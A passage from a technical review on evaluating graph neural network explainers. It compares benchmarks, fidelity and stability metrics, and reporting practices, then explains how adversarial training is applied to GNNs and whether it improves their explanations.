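A high ratio is good evidence against an explainer, but a low ratio doesn't show that the explainer is reliable. The representation may change in ways that don't affect the prediction, and the ratio can then be low even if the explanation has changed and become wrong. The formula also divides by each original score, so it needs adjusting for masks that contain zeros.

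### A test that separates the two

A more direct approach is to test the old and new explanations on the altered graph. This is possible because the rule protecting the marked edges keeps the whole old explanation in the graph. The evaluator deletes the edges that appear only in the old explanation, restores them, and then deletes those that appear only in the new one. Deleting an equal number of random edges controls for the damage that any deletion causes. The table shows how to interpret the results.

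| Deleting the old edges | Deleting the new edges | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability falls sharply | Little change | The model still relies on the old evidence, and the explainer is wrong |
| Little change | Probability falls sharply | The model's reasons changed, and the explainer reported it |
| Probability falls sharply | Probability falls sharply | The model uses both, and each explanation is incomplete |
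| Little change | Little change | Either set may be enough alone, or neither may matter |

In the last case, the evaluator should also delete both sets together. If the probability then falls, the evidence was redundant, as with the two nitro groups in the earlier example, and the explainer's fault is that it presented only one set. Repeating the deletions on the original graph would show whether the new evidence already mattered before the attack.

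Li, Pang and colleagues count how many marked edges change, which cannot distinguish these cases. Adding the deletion test would require only a few more runs of the GNN for each attacked graph. The test has the same out-of-distribution problem as fidelity scores, but the random control and small deletions limit that problem.

An evaluator can avoid deletions by attacking explanations of a model whose rule is known, such as one of the decision-tree GNNs of Müller and colleagues. Suppose such a model classifies a molecule as mutagenic whenever it contains a nitrogen atom bonded to two oxygens. If an attack leaves the original nitro group alone and creates no other, the reason for the prediction cannot have changed, so an explainer that now marks something else is wrong. However, a simple, readable model may be easier to explain than the models people actually use.

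Repeating an attack across several models and explainers would help to show, in ordinary cases, whether the explainer or the model causes the fragility. The explainer is the likely cause if it is fragile on every model while other explainers are not, and the model is the likely cause if every explainer is fragile on it but stable on another model. The models should include several trained from different random starting weights, because an attack on a single trained GNN may mostly measure that model's own fragility. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) found that a GNN's robustness can vary substantially with these weights, so it trains a new GNN for each of ten seeds instead of rerunning the explainer on a single one.

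## Comparing explainers across models and datasets

The best explainer varies between comparisons, even within a single study. *GraphFramEx*, which covers node classification, found that personalized PageRank was the most accurate method on artificial graphs with planted motifs. PageRank ranks parts of a graph by how often a random walk that keeps restarting at the target node reaches them, without using the model. On ten real graphs, plain gradients had the best average characterization score, although they were among the least accurate methods on the artificial graphs. GNNExplainer did best at explaining correctly detected fraud in a network of eBay transactions.

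Some of this disagreement reflects real differences between datasets. Some of it comes from choices that the evaluator makes before computing any score.

### The label and the mask

An explainer can target either the label the model predicted or the true label. *GraphFramEx* calls these explaining the model and explaining the phenomenon, and adjusts the fidelity scores to match. Suppose a paper in Cora is about neural networks, the model labels it "theory", and deleting the explanation changes the label to "genetic algorithms". Fid+ is 1 for the model, because the label changed, but 0 for the phenomenon, because both labels are wrong. The two versions agree when the model's original prediction is correct.

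The choice therefore matters most when the model is often wrong. The GCNs in this study were 80% accurate on Cora but only 29% accurate on Actor, a network of film actors, so most explanations on Actor explain wrong predictions. On five of the real datasets, explainers generally scored lower on wrong predictions than on correct ones, and only plain gradients still explained the model well when it was wrong, so an evaluator should report the two groups separately.

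The next choice is between a soft mask, which keeps each selected edge at its own weight, and a hard mask, which gives every selected edge full weight. In the nitrobenzene example, the top five edges include two ring bonds with scores of 0.3. A soft mask passes their messages at 30% strength and a hard mask passes them in full, so the same explanation can get two values of Fid−. Both masks test which edges the explainer selected, but a soft mask also tests the scale of its scores. It seems sensible to test whichever form the user will see.

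*GraphFramEx* reports results for all four combinations of label and mask. Plain gradients had the best average over the four. Occlusion was best at explaining the model with hard masks, but it took about 10,000 times as long.

### Matching the size of explanations

Explainers return explanations of different sizes by default, and larger explanations tend to have better fidelity scores. This table uses invented numbers to show how this difference in size can reverse a ranking. The last column is the characterization score with equal weights.

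| Explainer and size (invented) | Fid+ | Fid− | Characterization score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, default size (12 edges) | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.74 |
| B, default size (4 edges) | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| A, cut to 4 edges | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| B, extended to 12 edges | 0.65 | 0.04 | 0.78 |

By default, explainer A returns twelve edges and scores 0.74, while explainer B returns four and scores 0.59. When both return four edges, B scores 0.59 and A scores 0.35. When both return twelve, B scores 0.78 and A scores 0.74. A's lead at the default sizes therefore came entirely from returning more edges.

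*GraphFramEx* recommends top-$k$ among the three ways to cut an explanation described earlier. If a fixed share of the edges is kept, the explanation's size depends on the graph, and if a threshold is used, it depends on how the explainer scales its scores. The study tested eight sizes from 1 to 100 edges and used 10 for its main results because a person can still read an explanation of that size.

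Comparing explainers at a single explanation size is not enough, because their ranking can also change from one matched size to another. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* compares its own method with SubgraphX on BA-2Motif. SubgraphX had higher fidelity at budgets of six and eight edges, but the new method did at ten and twelve. SubgraphX's fidelity fell from about 0.8 to 0.6 as the budget grew. In a repeat on 20 graphs, the new method's fidelity rose from 0.50 at eight edges to 0.92 at ten.

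That jump is odd, because a house has six edges and should fit within a budget of eight. This is possibly because graph software often stores each connection as two directed edges. A budget of ten would then allow five connections, enough for a five-node cycle. *GraphFramEx* distinguishes directed from undirected top-$k$ for this reason. If a study reports only "ten edges", readers can't tell whether it means five connections or ten.

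A budget is also only an upper limit, so the new method can leave part of it unused. The researchers suggest that SubgraphX instead filled its larger budgets with peripheral edges that diluted the explanation. They also ran GNNExplainer and PGExplainer and kept the top edges from each mask. Even at equal size, these explanations were not comparable with the others, because the top edges need not be connected, whereas SubgraphX and the new method search only connected subgraphs.

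Comparing edge scores with node scores requires converting one to the other, and either conversion can distort the scores. *GraphFramEx* converts node scores to edge scores by giving each edge the average score of its two endpoints. An edge between a node that scores 1 and a node that scores 0 then gets 0.5, whether or not the model uses it. To convert edge scores to node scores, one can give each node the average score of its edges. If a hub has one edge that scores 1 and nine that score 0, the hub gets 0.1 and looks unimportant, although the only important edge connects to it.

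### Twelve explainers on eight architectures

*Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks* (Longa, Azzolin and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest test of how the choice of GNN affects its explanations. It applies twelve explainers to eight architectures on six artificial datasets, four for graph classification and two for node classification. Plain gradients and integrated gradients are each counted twice among the twelve, once for nodes and once for edges.

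They explained only correct predictions on the training data, and scored each explanation by fidelity and by its AUROC against the known answer. They aimed to exclude any model with a training accuracy below 95%, to avoid explaining models that had learned nothing sensible. This removed the GAT from four datasets and GraphSAGE from three. GraphSAGE handles a node's own features separately from those of its neighbours.

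The table shows which architectures and explainers did best or worst on average. The Chebyshev network collects information from nodes several steps away in a single layer.

| | Graph classification | Node classification |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest architecture, by known answer | GCN | GraphSAGE |
| Easiest architecture, by fidelity | GCN | GIN |
| Hardest architecture, by both | GIN | Chebyshev network |
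| Best explainer, by both | SubgraphX | GNNExplainer |
| Better type of mask | Edges | Nodes |

The GIN was the hardest architecture to explain when classifying graphs but had the best fidelity when classifying nodes. Longa and colleagues suggest that GCNs may have an advantage because researchers developed most explainers on them. But the models also differed in size. On the dataset that combines grids and houses, the GCN had four message-passing layers of 60 units and the GIN had two of 30. The paper lists one trained model for each architecture and dataset, so variation between training runs may also contribute to the differences in results.

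How well an explainer performs also depends on the architecture. On Cora, *GraphFramEx* found that GNNExplainer gave sufficient explanations only for a GAT, while integrated gradients did much better on a GIN than on the other two architectures. Fid+ results were more consistent. A ranking from a single GCN is therefore weak evidence about which explainer to use on another model.

More generally, many of the models learned to recognise one class and predicted the other by default, as the decision-tree GNN on BA-2Motif did. In one dataset, every graph contains a house in a single colour, blue for one class and green for the other. Although the classes differ only in this colour, each pairing of model and explainer did well on only one of them, and which one varied between pairings. Explanations of a class that a model predicts by default can therefore be misleading.

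Longa and colleagues kept only the best-explained class for each combination before ranking, so their averages describe the best case. They also discarded any explanation whose scores were all nearly equal. Discarding these is reasonable when studying informative explanations, but it removes an explainer's failures from its average. Evaluators who do this should report how many explanations remain.

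Their fidelity score does not fully control for explanation size either. It rescales each mask to run from 0 to 1, then averages over 99 thresholds. Suppose two explainers rank ten nodes identically, but one spaces its scores evenly while the other gives the top node 1 and the rest less than 0.1. At most thresholds, the second explainer's explanation contains only one node, so the two can get very different fidelity scores for the same ranking. This matters most for node classification, where the researchers measured only sufficiency, which they acknowledge favours larger explanations.

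Another of their datasets shows why a correct explanation can have poor fidelity. The label depends on whether a graph contains one star, two, or more than two. Given only the stars, every model predicted "more than two", even for a single star. These models add up their node representations, so removing the rest of the graph greatly changes the total. The correct explanation therefore had poor fidelity for two of the three classes.

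### Seeds and baselines

Random seeds can vary the explainer, the trained model or the sample of predictions, and an evaluator should say which of these they vary. *GraphFramEx* explained 100 test nodes per dataset and averaged the results over five seeds. The variation across seeds was small compared with the differences between many of the explainers.

*Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* counts one method's lead over another as real only if it exceeds $3\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2}$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two methods' standard deviations across seeds. With six edges on MUTAG, one version of the new method led SubgraphX by 0.041, above the threshold of 0.032. The other version led by 0.031, below its threshold of 0.041. The rule is useful, but the seeds varied only the explainer's search, so a lead that passes could still disappear on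 a retrained GNN.

Random edges are the minimum baseline. *GraphFramEx* adds PageRank and Distance, two baselines that use the graph's structure but not the model. Distance marks the edges nearest the target node. PageRank's success on the artificial graphs shows that an explainer can score well on them by choosing edges near the target, so a high score there is poor evidence that it has found what the model uses. On the real graphs, only plain gradients, Occlusion and Distance reached a Fid+ above 0.6 in any of the four settings. Deleting the edges around a node often changes its predicted label, so an explainer that cannot beat Distance may have found nothing more specific than that nearby edges matter.

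### A comparison without known answers

Nerini and colleagues designed their framework for companies whose data have no known explanations. It measures running time and three properties, each computed separately for edges and features.

Stability compares two runs on the same input. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the two lists of edge scores,

$$\text{Stability} = 1 - \frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{s_1}{\lVert s_1 \rVert} - \frac{s_2}{\lVert s_2 \rVert} \right\rVert,$$

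averaged over many pairs of runs. The version for features averages two such scores, one for the target node and one for its neighbourhood.

Effective compactness is the number of changes, made in order of importance, needed to alter the prediction. The evaluator either deletes edges or replaces feature values with those of a typical example that the model predicts differently. A lower number is better, and the count stops at 100 because few people could take in a longer explanation.

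Pertinence asks whether the explainer's order works better than a random one. If $C(k)$ is the model's output after $k$ changes in the explainer's order, $C_{\text{rand}}(k)$ is the output after $k$ random changes, and $K$ is the effective compactness, the score is

$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\big[C(k) < C_{\text{rand}}(k)\big],$$

averaged over many random orders. The bracket counts 1 when the explainer's order lowers the output further and 0 otherwise, including when the two are equal.

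Suppose an explainer ranks nitrobenzene's two N–O bonds first. As before, deleting one lowers the probability of "mutagenic" from 0.90 to 0.70, and deleting both lowers it to 0.40, so effective compactness is 2. If no other bond matters, the explainer's ranking beats a random order with probability $7/9$ after one deletion and $35/36$ after two. Although the ranking is perfect, the explainer's pertinence is about 0.88.

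Ties cause a larger problem at the bottom of the scale. Nerini and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of a random explanation, though they acknowledge that ties can push scores below it. On this molecule, most deletions change nothing, so one random order beats another after the first deletion only 17% of the time. Counting each tie as half a success would put the random score at exactly 0.5.

The study tested eight explainers on GCNs and GATs across ten tasks, with one node task and one edge task from each of five datasets. It covered 100 predictions per task and generated about two million explanations in total. The table shows the averages for node classification. Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by its gradient.

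| Explainer | Pertinence, features | Pertinence, edges | Effective compactness, features | Effective compactness, edges | Stability, edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.94 | 0.86 | 25.1 | 38.4 | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.94 | 0.87 | 25.5 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.61 | 0.84 | 66.8 | 39.6 | 1.00 |
| Plain gradients | 0.61 | 0.68 | 50.3 | 42.1 | 1.00 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.90 | 0.54 | 32.2 | 42.8 | 0.96 |
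| GraphMask | 0.52 | 0.43 | 82.6 | 61.4 | 0.86 |

Most differences in edge compactness are small compared with their standard deviations, which are above 20. The differences in feature compactness are clearer. Part of Input×Gradient's advantage over plain gradients may come from the data. In Cora, the features record which words occur in a paper, and most are zero. Plain gradients can rank an absent word highly, but replacing its value with another paper's usually changes nothing. Input×Gradient gives every absent word a score of zero.

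GNNExplainer's stability of 0.96 looks inconsistent with the benchmark by Kosan and colleagues, in which its top ten edges often differed between runs. The stability formula can miss such changes. If an explainer gave every edge a score of 0.5 plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, its stability would be about 0.96 even though it ranked the edges at random. There is no evidence that GNNExplainer's masks look like this, but an evaluator should also report how much the top edges overlap between runs.

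Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default because it performs well and takes less than 0.03 seconds per explanation. Integrated gradients gives explanations of almost the same quality but takes 0.3 to 1.3 seconds. They advise against GraphMask. They set minimum scores of 0.8 for stability and 0.6 for pertinence, and suggest that effective compactness should be at most 10% of the features for node tasks and 25% for edge tasks. They set no general limit on the number of edges, because it depends on how densely connected the graph is.

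These thresholds are starting points, and Nerini and colleagues advise rechecking pertinence and compactness on new data, with 50 to 100 examples at first and at least 200 before deployment. Two masks of uniform random numbers would have a stability of about 0.65, so 0.8 is less demanding than it sounds. The recommendation covers only the eight explainers that met their requirements, which included handling both edges and features and having an open-source licence. PGExplainer and SubgraphX did not qualify.

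### Choosing explanations by several metrics

Most explainers optimise one objective, but evaluators score the resulting explanations on several. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* lets the user weight three properties during the search for an explanation: fidelity, interpretability and stability. Fidelity is a characterization score. Interpretability measures how closely the explanation resembles motifs that the user associates with the predicted class, and stability measures how closely it resembles explanations of slightly altered graphs.

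The search has two stages. The first finds the best explanation of the original graph and of ten altered copies, using only fidelity and interpretability. Its reward for an explanation is

$$R = w_f \cdot \text{fidelity} + w_i \cdot \text{interpretability},$$

where $w_f$ and $w_i$ are the user's weights and both measures are rescaled. The second stage searches the original graph again and adds a weighted stability score. If $E_0$ is the first-stage explanation of the original graph and $E_1$ to $E_{10}$ are those of the copies, the stability of a candidate $G'$ is

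$$\text{stab}(G') = \sum_{i=0}^{10} R(E_i)\,\text{sim}(G', E_i).$$

The stability score multiplies similarity by reward, so it depends on the other two measures. Suppose a candidate has a similarity of 0.8 to all eleven explanations. If each explanation has a reward of 3, the candidate's stability is $11 \times 3 \times 0.8 = 26.4$. If each has a reward of 6, its stability is 52.8, although the similarities are unchanged. Changing the user's weights can also change the score without changing any explanation.

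The paper acknowledges this dependence, which affects how to read its results. In the repeated runs on MUTAG, one version's stability rose 56%, from 29.4 with six edges to 46.0 with twelve, while its fidelity rose 82%. If fidelity on the altered copies rose as much, the explanations may have become less similar. The paper also reports that stability and fidelity are strongly correlated on MUTAG and that the stability weight has almost no effect there. The formula makes some correlation likely on any dataset.

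The dependence does not explain every result. With six and eight edges on BA-2Motif, SubgraphX had higher fidelity and interpretability, but the new method still had higher stability. Its explanations were probably more consistent there, as expected of a method that optimises for consistency. Averaging the similarities to the ten altered copies, without the rewards, would measure consistency separately.

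The new method also receives a library of motifs that SubgraphX does not. To check whether this was an unfair advantage, the researchers removed interpretability from the objective and reran the method on MUTAG. Fidelity changed by less than 0.01, which is within the variation between seeds. A similar check would be useful in any comparison where one explainer gets extra information.

### What a report must disclose

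For another group to repeat a comparison, the report needs to include:

- **The data.** Give the exact version of each dataset, the split, and whether the explained examples come from the training or test set.
- **The models.** Release the trained weights and give the architecture, number of layers, type of readout, and accuracy for each class.
- **The predictions explained.** State which label the explainer targeted, how many predictions were correct, and how many explanations each filter removed.
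- **The explainers.** List the settings, software versions, running times and any extra inputs, such as a motif library.
- **The masks.** Say whether they are hard or soft, and how the evaluator normalised them, broke ties, and converted between node and edge scores.
- **The size.** Give results at several sizes, with the actual number of edges returned, and state whether a connection counts once or twice.
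- **The metrics.** Publish the code, including how it deletes edges and features. Nerini and colleagues built their framework as a proprietary library and offer only selected snippets on request, so others would have to rebuild it from the published pseudocode.
- **The seeds.** Say how many there were and what each one varied. *Controllable GNN Explanations via Multi-Metric Preference Selection* gives three seeds in its text and five in its tables, which changes how far a reader can trust the standard deviations.
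- **The scores.** Release the score for each prediction, along with those of random and structural baselines at the same size, so that others can recompute the ranking with different choices.

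## How adversarial training is applied to graph neural networks

The tests and comparisons so far have taken the trained model as given. But even a perfect explainer can only identify fragile evidence if that is what the model relies on. Adversarial training is meant to fix this by training the model on worst-case altered inputs, so that it learns to rely on evidence that small changes cannot disturb.

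Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $L$ for its loss on an input $x$ with true label $y$, and $\delta$ for a change to the input. The perturbation set $\mathcal{S}$ contains every change that the budget allows. The inner maximization represents an attacker finding the change that increases the loss most, and the outer minimization represents the developer finding weights that keep this worst-case loss low. The objective assumes that no change in $\mathcal{S}$ alters the true label, because it keeps $y$ as the label for every perturbed input.

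### One training step

Suppose a linear model scores an input by $w \cdot x$, and a higher score means more confidence in the correct class. If $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $x = (0.5, 0.5, 1)$, the score is 1. The attacker may change each feature by at most $\varepsilon = 0.1$.

The worst change lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative one. The altered input is $(0.4, 0.6, 0.9)$ and its score is 0.65. The fall is

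$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = 0.1 \times (2 + 1 + 0.5) = 0.35,$$

and it would be the same for any other input.

The developer then takes an ordinary gradient step on the weights, using the altered input instead of the original. With the logistic loss $\ln(1 + e^{-\text{score}})$ and a learning rate of 1, the new weights are about $(2.14, -0.79, 0.81)$, and the worst-case score for this input rises from 0.65 to 1.11. Because the weights have changed, the developer must compute a new attack for the next step.

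Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method, which finds the change in a single step:

$$\delta = \varepsilon\, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

For a linear model this is exactly the worst change. In a neural network the gradient shifts as the input moves, so one large step can miss. Projected gradient descent takes several smaller steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputes the gradient each time:

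$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\, \text{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The projection $\Pi$ moves the input to the nearest point within the budget. With $\alpha = 0.04$, the first feature in the example goes from 0.50 to 0.46, then 0.42, then 0.38. The last value is outside the budget, so the projection moves it back to 0.40.

Projected gradient descent is not guaranteed to find the allowed input change that most increases a deep network's loss. To test how much the starting point matters, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses were tightly clustered with no outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not raise the loss much further.

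Training on worst-case changes to the input protects a network against attacks better than training on random changes, which mostly cancel out. A network that Goodfellow and colleagues trained on handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Adversarial training cut this error to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86% to 90%.

### Perturbing features, hidden representations or edges

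An attacker can change more than one part of a graph, and the node features are the simplest choice. In nitrobenzene, with a budget of 0.1, the attacker can change an oxygen atom's features from $(0, 0, 1)$ to $(0.1, 0.1, 0.9)$. No real atom has these features, but the change is small and the gradient is easy to compute.

Loveland and colleagues perturb either the features or a hidden layer. Their objective adds the loss on the altered input to the loss on the original:

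$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\lVert \phi \rVert_p < \varepsilon}\; L(\theta, X, A, Y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, X_n + \phi, A, Y).$$

$X_n$ holds the node representations after $n$ message-passing steps, so $X_0$ is the original feature table, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the altered input. They find $\phi$ with the fast gradient sign method. They perturb a hidden layer because each representation there summarises a node's neighbourhood, so changing it should imitate a change to the edges without altering the adjacency matrix.

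Some variants, called "virtual" adversarial training, need no labels. They look for the change that most alters the model's own output, then train the model to reduce that effect. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Cui and colleagues, 2024) lists several of these methods among the defences for GNNs.

Perturbing the edges directly is harder, since an edge is either present or absent. For node classification, Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, write the objective as

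$$\min_{\theta} \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\big(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\big),$$

where $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the set of graphs within the budget and $m$ is the number of labelled nodes. One altered graph has to serve against all the nodes at once. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, describe how projected gradient descent works here. As in GXAttack, the attacker gives each possible edge flip a probability and adjusts the probabilities by gradient ascent. After each step, a projection keeps the expected number of flips within the budget. At the end, the attacker draws 100 graphs that respect the budget and keeps the most damaging one.

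The number of possible edge flips grows with the square of the number of nodes. Gosch and colleagues note that a full search on ogbn-arxiv would need terabytes of memory, so they update a random block of flips at a time, which needs less than 20 gigabytes. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) points out that graph transformers use position encodings and attention rules defined only for whole edges, so an attacker must first build a smooth approximation of them.

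### What feature perturbations do to edge importance

The linear example extends to one message-passing layer. Suppose a node's score is the sum of $w \cdot x_v$ over its neighbours $v$. Deleting the edge to $v$ subtracts $w \cdot x_v$ from the score, and the gradient with respect to that edge's weight is also $w \cdot x_v$, so deletion and the gradient give the edge the same importance.

If the attacker can now move every neighbour's features by up to 0.1, the worst case for three neighbours lowers the score by $3 \times 0.35 = 1.05$, whichever nodes they are. This drop depends on the number of neighbours and the size of $w$, but not on $w \cdot x_v$ for any particular edge. Training against feature changes can therefore affect an edge's importance only through $w$. The table gives the importance of three edges under the original weights and two altered versions.

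| Neighbour's features | $w = (2, -1, 0.5)$ | All weights halved | Third weight cut to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| (0, 0, 2) | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| (0, 1, 0) | −1.0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |

Halving all the weights leaves the ranking unchanged. The explanation would look more stable in absolute terms, as the Lipschitz bounds suggest, but a user who sees only the top edge would see the same edge. The ranking changes only if training shrinks some weights more than others, as in the last column. This can happen, but the feature attack isn't designed to cause it.

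The pressure to shrink $w$ also fades once the model is confident even in the worst case, because shrinking the weights further then barely reduces the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that the term $\varepsilon \sum |w_i|$ is inside the loss, whereas an ordinary penalty on large weights is added to it.

Perturbing the hidden layer does not solve the problem in this example. The node's hidden representation is the sum of its neighbours' features, $(0.4, 1, 2)$, and moving each entry by 0.1 again gives a penalty of 0.35, whatever the edges are. Deleting the edge to the second neighbour changes the third entry by 2, which is twenty times the budget. A budget of 2 would allow that deletion, but also many changes that no deletion could produce.

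A network can also weaken perturbations to its hidden values by making those values very large. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this happened in networks with unbounded hidden units, which include the ReLU units of a GCN. If a network multiplies its hidden values by ten and divides the next layer's weights by ten, its predictions stay the same, but a perturbation of fixed size has only a tenth of the effect.

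An edge attack acts directly on edge importance. If the attacker may delete one edge, the most damaging choice is the edge with the highest $w \cdot x_v$, so training penalises reliance on any single edge. Loveland and colleagues likewise advise perturbing whichever component the explanation is about. However, the model may then rely on many edges instead, which may make its explanations larger. In nitrobenzene, deleting an N–O bond also destroys the nitro group, so training the model to predict "mutagenic" anyway would teach it to ignore the evidence that a chemist wants it to use.

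A real GNN is not linear, and feature attacks may change which edges matter in ways this example leaves out. But the example shows that there is no general reason to expect feature perturbations to improve edge explanations.

### The argument from image models

The hope that adversarial training would improve explanations came from work on images. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues plotted the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, with no processing except scaling and clipping. The plots looked like noise for ordinary networks, but for adversarially trained networks they lined up with features that people notice, such as the outlines of objects.

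Their explanation is that the perturbation set consists of changes that people ignore, so a model that learns to ignore them becomes more like a human viewer. They illustrate this with an artificial task in which one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and many others are each barely related to it. An ordinary classifier averages the weak features and gets more than 99% right, but an attacker who shifts each of them slightly can push its accuracy below 1%. Adversarial training produces a classifier that uses only the strong feature and gets 95% right with or without an attack.

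An explanation of the second classifier would be easier to understand and much shorter because the classifier itself is different. The explainer is no better at identifying what a model uses, and the second classifier is less accurate on ordinary inputs.

Tsipras and colleagues called their gradient experiments exploratory. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020), a review, cautions that claims about alignment with human vision rest mostly on pictures of what the models respond to, and that testing them properly would require human subjects. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) later measured the effect, reporting a correlation of +0.56 between gradient size and image edges for robust models and −0.45 for ordinary ones. The difference is clear, but an edge detector would also score well on this measure without using the model.

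*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) compared gradients with an independent estimate of the direction in which an image becomes more realistic. The similarity rose with robustness up to an intermediate level, then fell. A developer therefore has to tune $\varepsilon$, and testing only one value could miss the benefit or overstate it.

*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) summarises a theory from the same line of work in choosing adversarially trained networks for its own explanations. If a classifier resists changes that make an image unrealistic more than it resists realistic changes, its gradients must point roughly along the realistic ones. Gradients like these may also make a classifier more robust. *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Adversarial Robustness?* (2022) raised this question, and the 2024 study found that training a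 model's gradients to follow image edges made it more robust.

Little of this carries over to graphs automatically. People can agree that a slightly noisier photograph still shows a dog, but they have no comparable sense of which changes to a graph are negligible. Realistic changes to a molecule are also discrete, because one atom replaces another, so there is no continuous range of realistic molecules along which to follow a gradient.

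Another argument for adversarial training, independent of human perception, is that it constrains a classifier's gradients. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) cites a result that an ordinary classifier's gradients can take almost any form without affecting its loss or accuracy. In adversarial training, the gradients do affect the loss, because the attack follows them and the loss depends on what the attack finds. This seems especially relevant to GNNs. An ordinary GNN for molecules is trained only on atoms that are either nitrogen or not, so nothing in training determines its output for values in between, where a gradient is measured. Perturbing the features trains the model on those intermediate values. If this is the main benefit, adversarial training should help gradient-based explanations of features more than explainers that mask or delete whole edges.

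### When a model memorises the graph

One should check that adversarial training makes a GNN robust before asking whether it improves the GNN's explanations. Gosch and colleagues found that the earlier evidence of robustness was flawed.

Most earlier studies were transductive, meaning the model is trained on the whole graph, including the test nodes, with only the test labels hidden. The attacker later alters this same graph. Gosch and colleagues prove that a model could then be perfectly robust by storing the original graph and using it in place of the altered one for each prediction. Such a model would ignore every change, malicious or not, and would have learned nothing about resisting attacks on new data.

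Real models don't store the graph explicitly, but they can come close to doing so. Earlier studies usually combined adversarial training with self-training, in which an ordinary model first labels the unlabelled nodes, and a second model then trains on these labels as well as the real ones. Because the first model labels the test nodes using the unaltered graph, information about the correct answers leaks into training. On the Cora citation network, most of a GCN's gain in robustness came from self-training, and adversarial training without it could even make the model less robust. GPRGNN, a more flexible model, largely memorised which label went with which node's features when trained with both methods. Its accuracy was 82.0% on the original graph and 81.7% after an attack that could change as many edges as the graph contains.

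Gosch and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments in an inductive setting, where the test nodes are absent during training. The table gives accuracy on CiteSeer after attacks that were adapted to each model's defences and could change up to 25% of the edges. APPNP spreads information through the graph by personalized PageRank.

| Model | Ordinary training | Self-training | Self-training and adversarial training |
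|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 45.3 | 54.5 | 56.2 |
| GAT | 29.4 | 38.6 | 53.7 |
| APPNP | 48.3 | 54.0 | 56.4 |
| GPRGNN | 50.8 | 63.7 | 70.1 |

The main comparison is between GPRGNN with self-training and adversarial training (70.1%) and an ordinary GCN (45.3%). Of the 24.8-point difference, 5.5 points come from the architecture, 12.9 from self-training and only 6.4 from adversarial training. For the GCN, adversarial training added just 1.7 points to self-training. These results are averages over three data splits, with standard errors of up to about five points, so the smaller gains are uncertain. GAT's gain of about 15 points is more convincing.

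The GCN's small gain fits the linear example. A GCN's formula fixes how much each neighbour counts, so training can adjust only the weights applied to the features. GPRGNN can also learn how much to use nodes at each distance. A study of explanations that uses only GCNs may therefore be testing adversarial training on the architecture where it can change the least. Such a study should also include a model self-trained without adversarial training. Otherwise, gains from self-training could be mistaken for gains from adversarial training.

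The increased robustness did not come with lower accuracy. GPRGNN with both kinds of training scored 73.7% on the unaltered CiteSeer graph, compared with 72.0% for the ordinary GCN. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found no trade-off between robustness and accuracy among defences against edge changes, whereas Tsipras and colleagues described one for images.

### Budgets that teach a model to ignore edges

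GPRGNN has a simple enough form that one can read part of its reasoning directly. A small neural network first turns each node's features into class scores, $H$. The model then spreads these scores through the graph:

$$\text{softmax}(T H), \qquad T = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \gamma_k \mathring{L}^k,$$

where $\mathring{L}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix with self-edges (written $\hat{A}$ in the GCN formula) and $\gamma_k$ is the learned weight on information from $k$ steps away. The entry $T_{uv}$ says how strongly node $v$'s scores count towards node $u$'s prediction, so nobody needs a post-hoc explainer to find out. But it adds up every route of up to ten steps between the two nodes, so it does not identify the edges that mattered along the way. The network that computes $H$ also remains opaque.

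This transparency exposed a problem with the budget in earlier studies, which limited only the total number of edge changes. On the Cora-ML citation network, a budget of 5% of the edges allows 798 changes, while most papers have fewer than three connections. An attacker can therefore replace every connection of many papers, which may change their correct labels.

When Gosch and colleagues trained GPRGNN against such attacks on a small social network, they found from $T$ that the model had learned almost to ignore the edges. On CiteSeer, the training made the model emphasise the differences between connected papers that message passing usually smooths out.

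A model that ignores edges is very robust to changes in them. Its edge explanations would pass any stability test, because no edge affects its output. An evaluator who compared only the stability of explanations before and after adversarial training would count such a model as a success.

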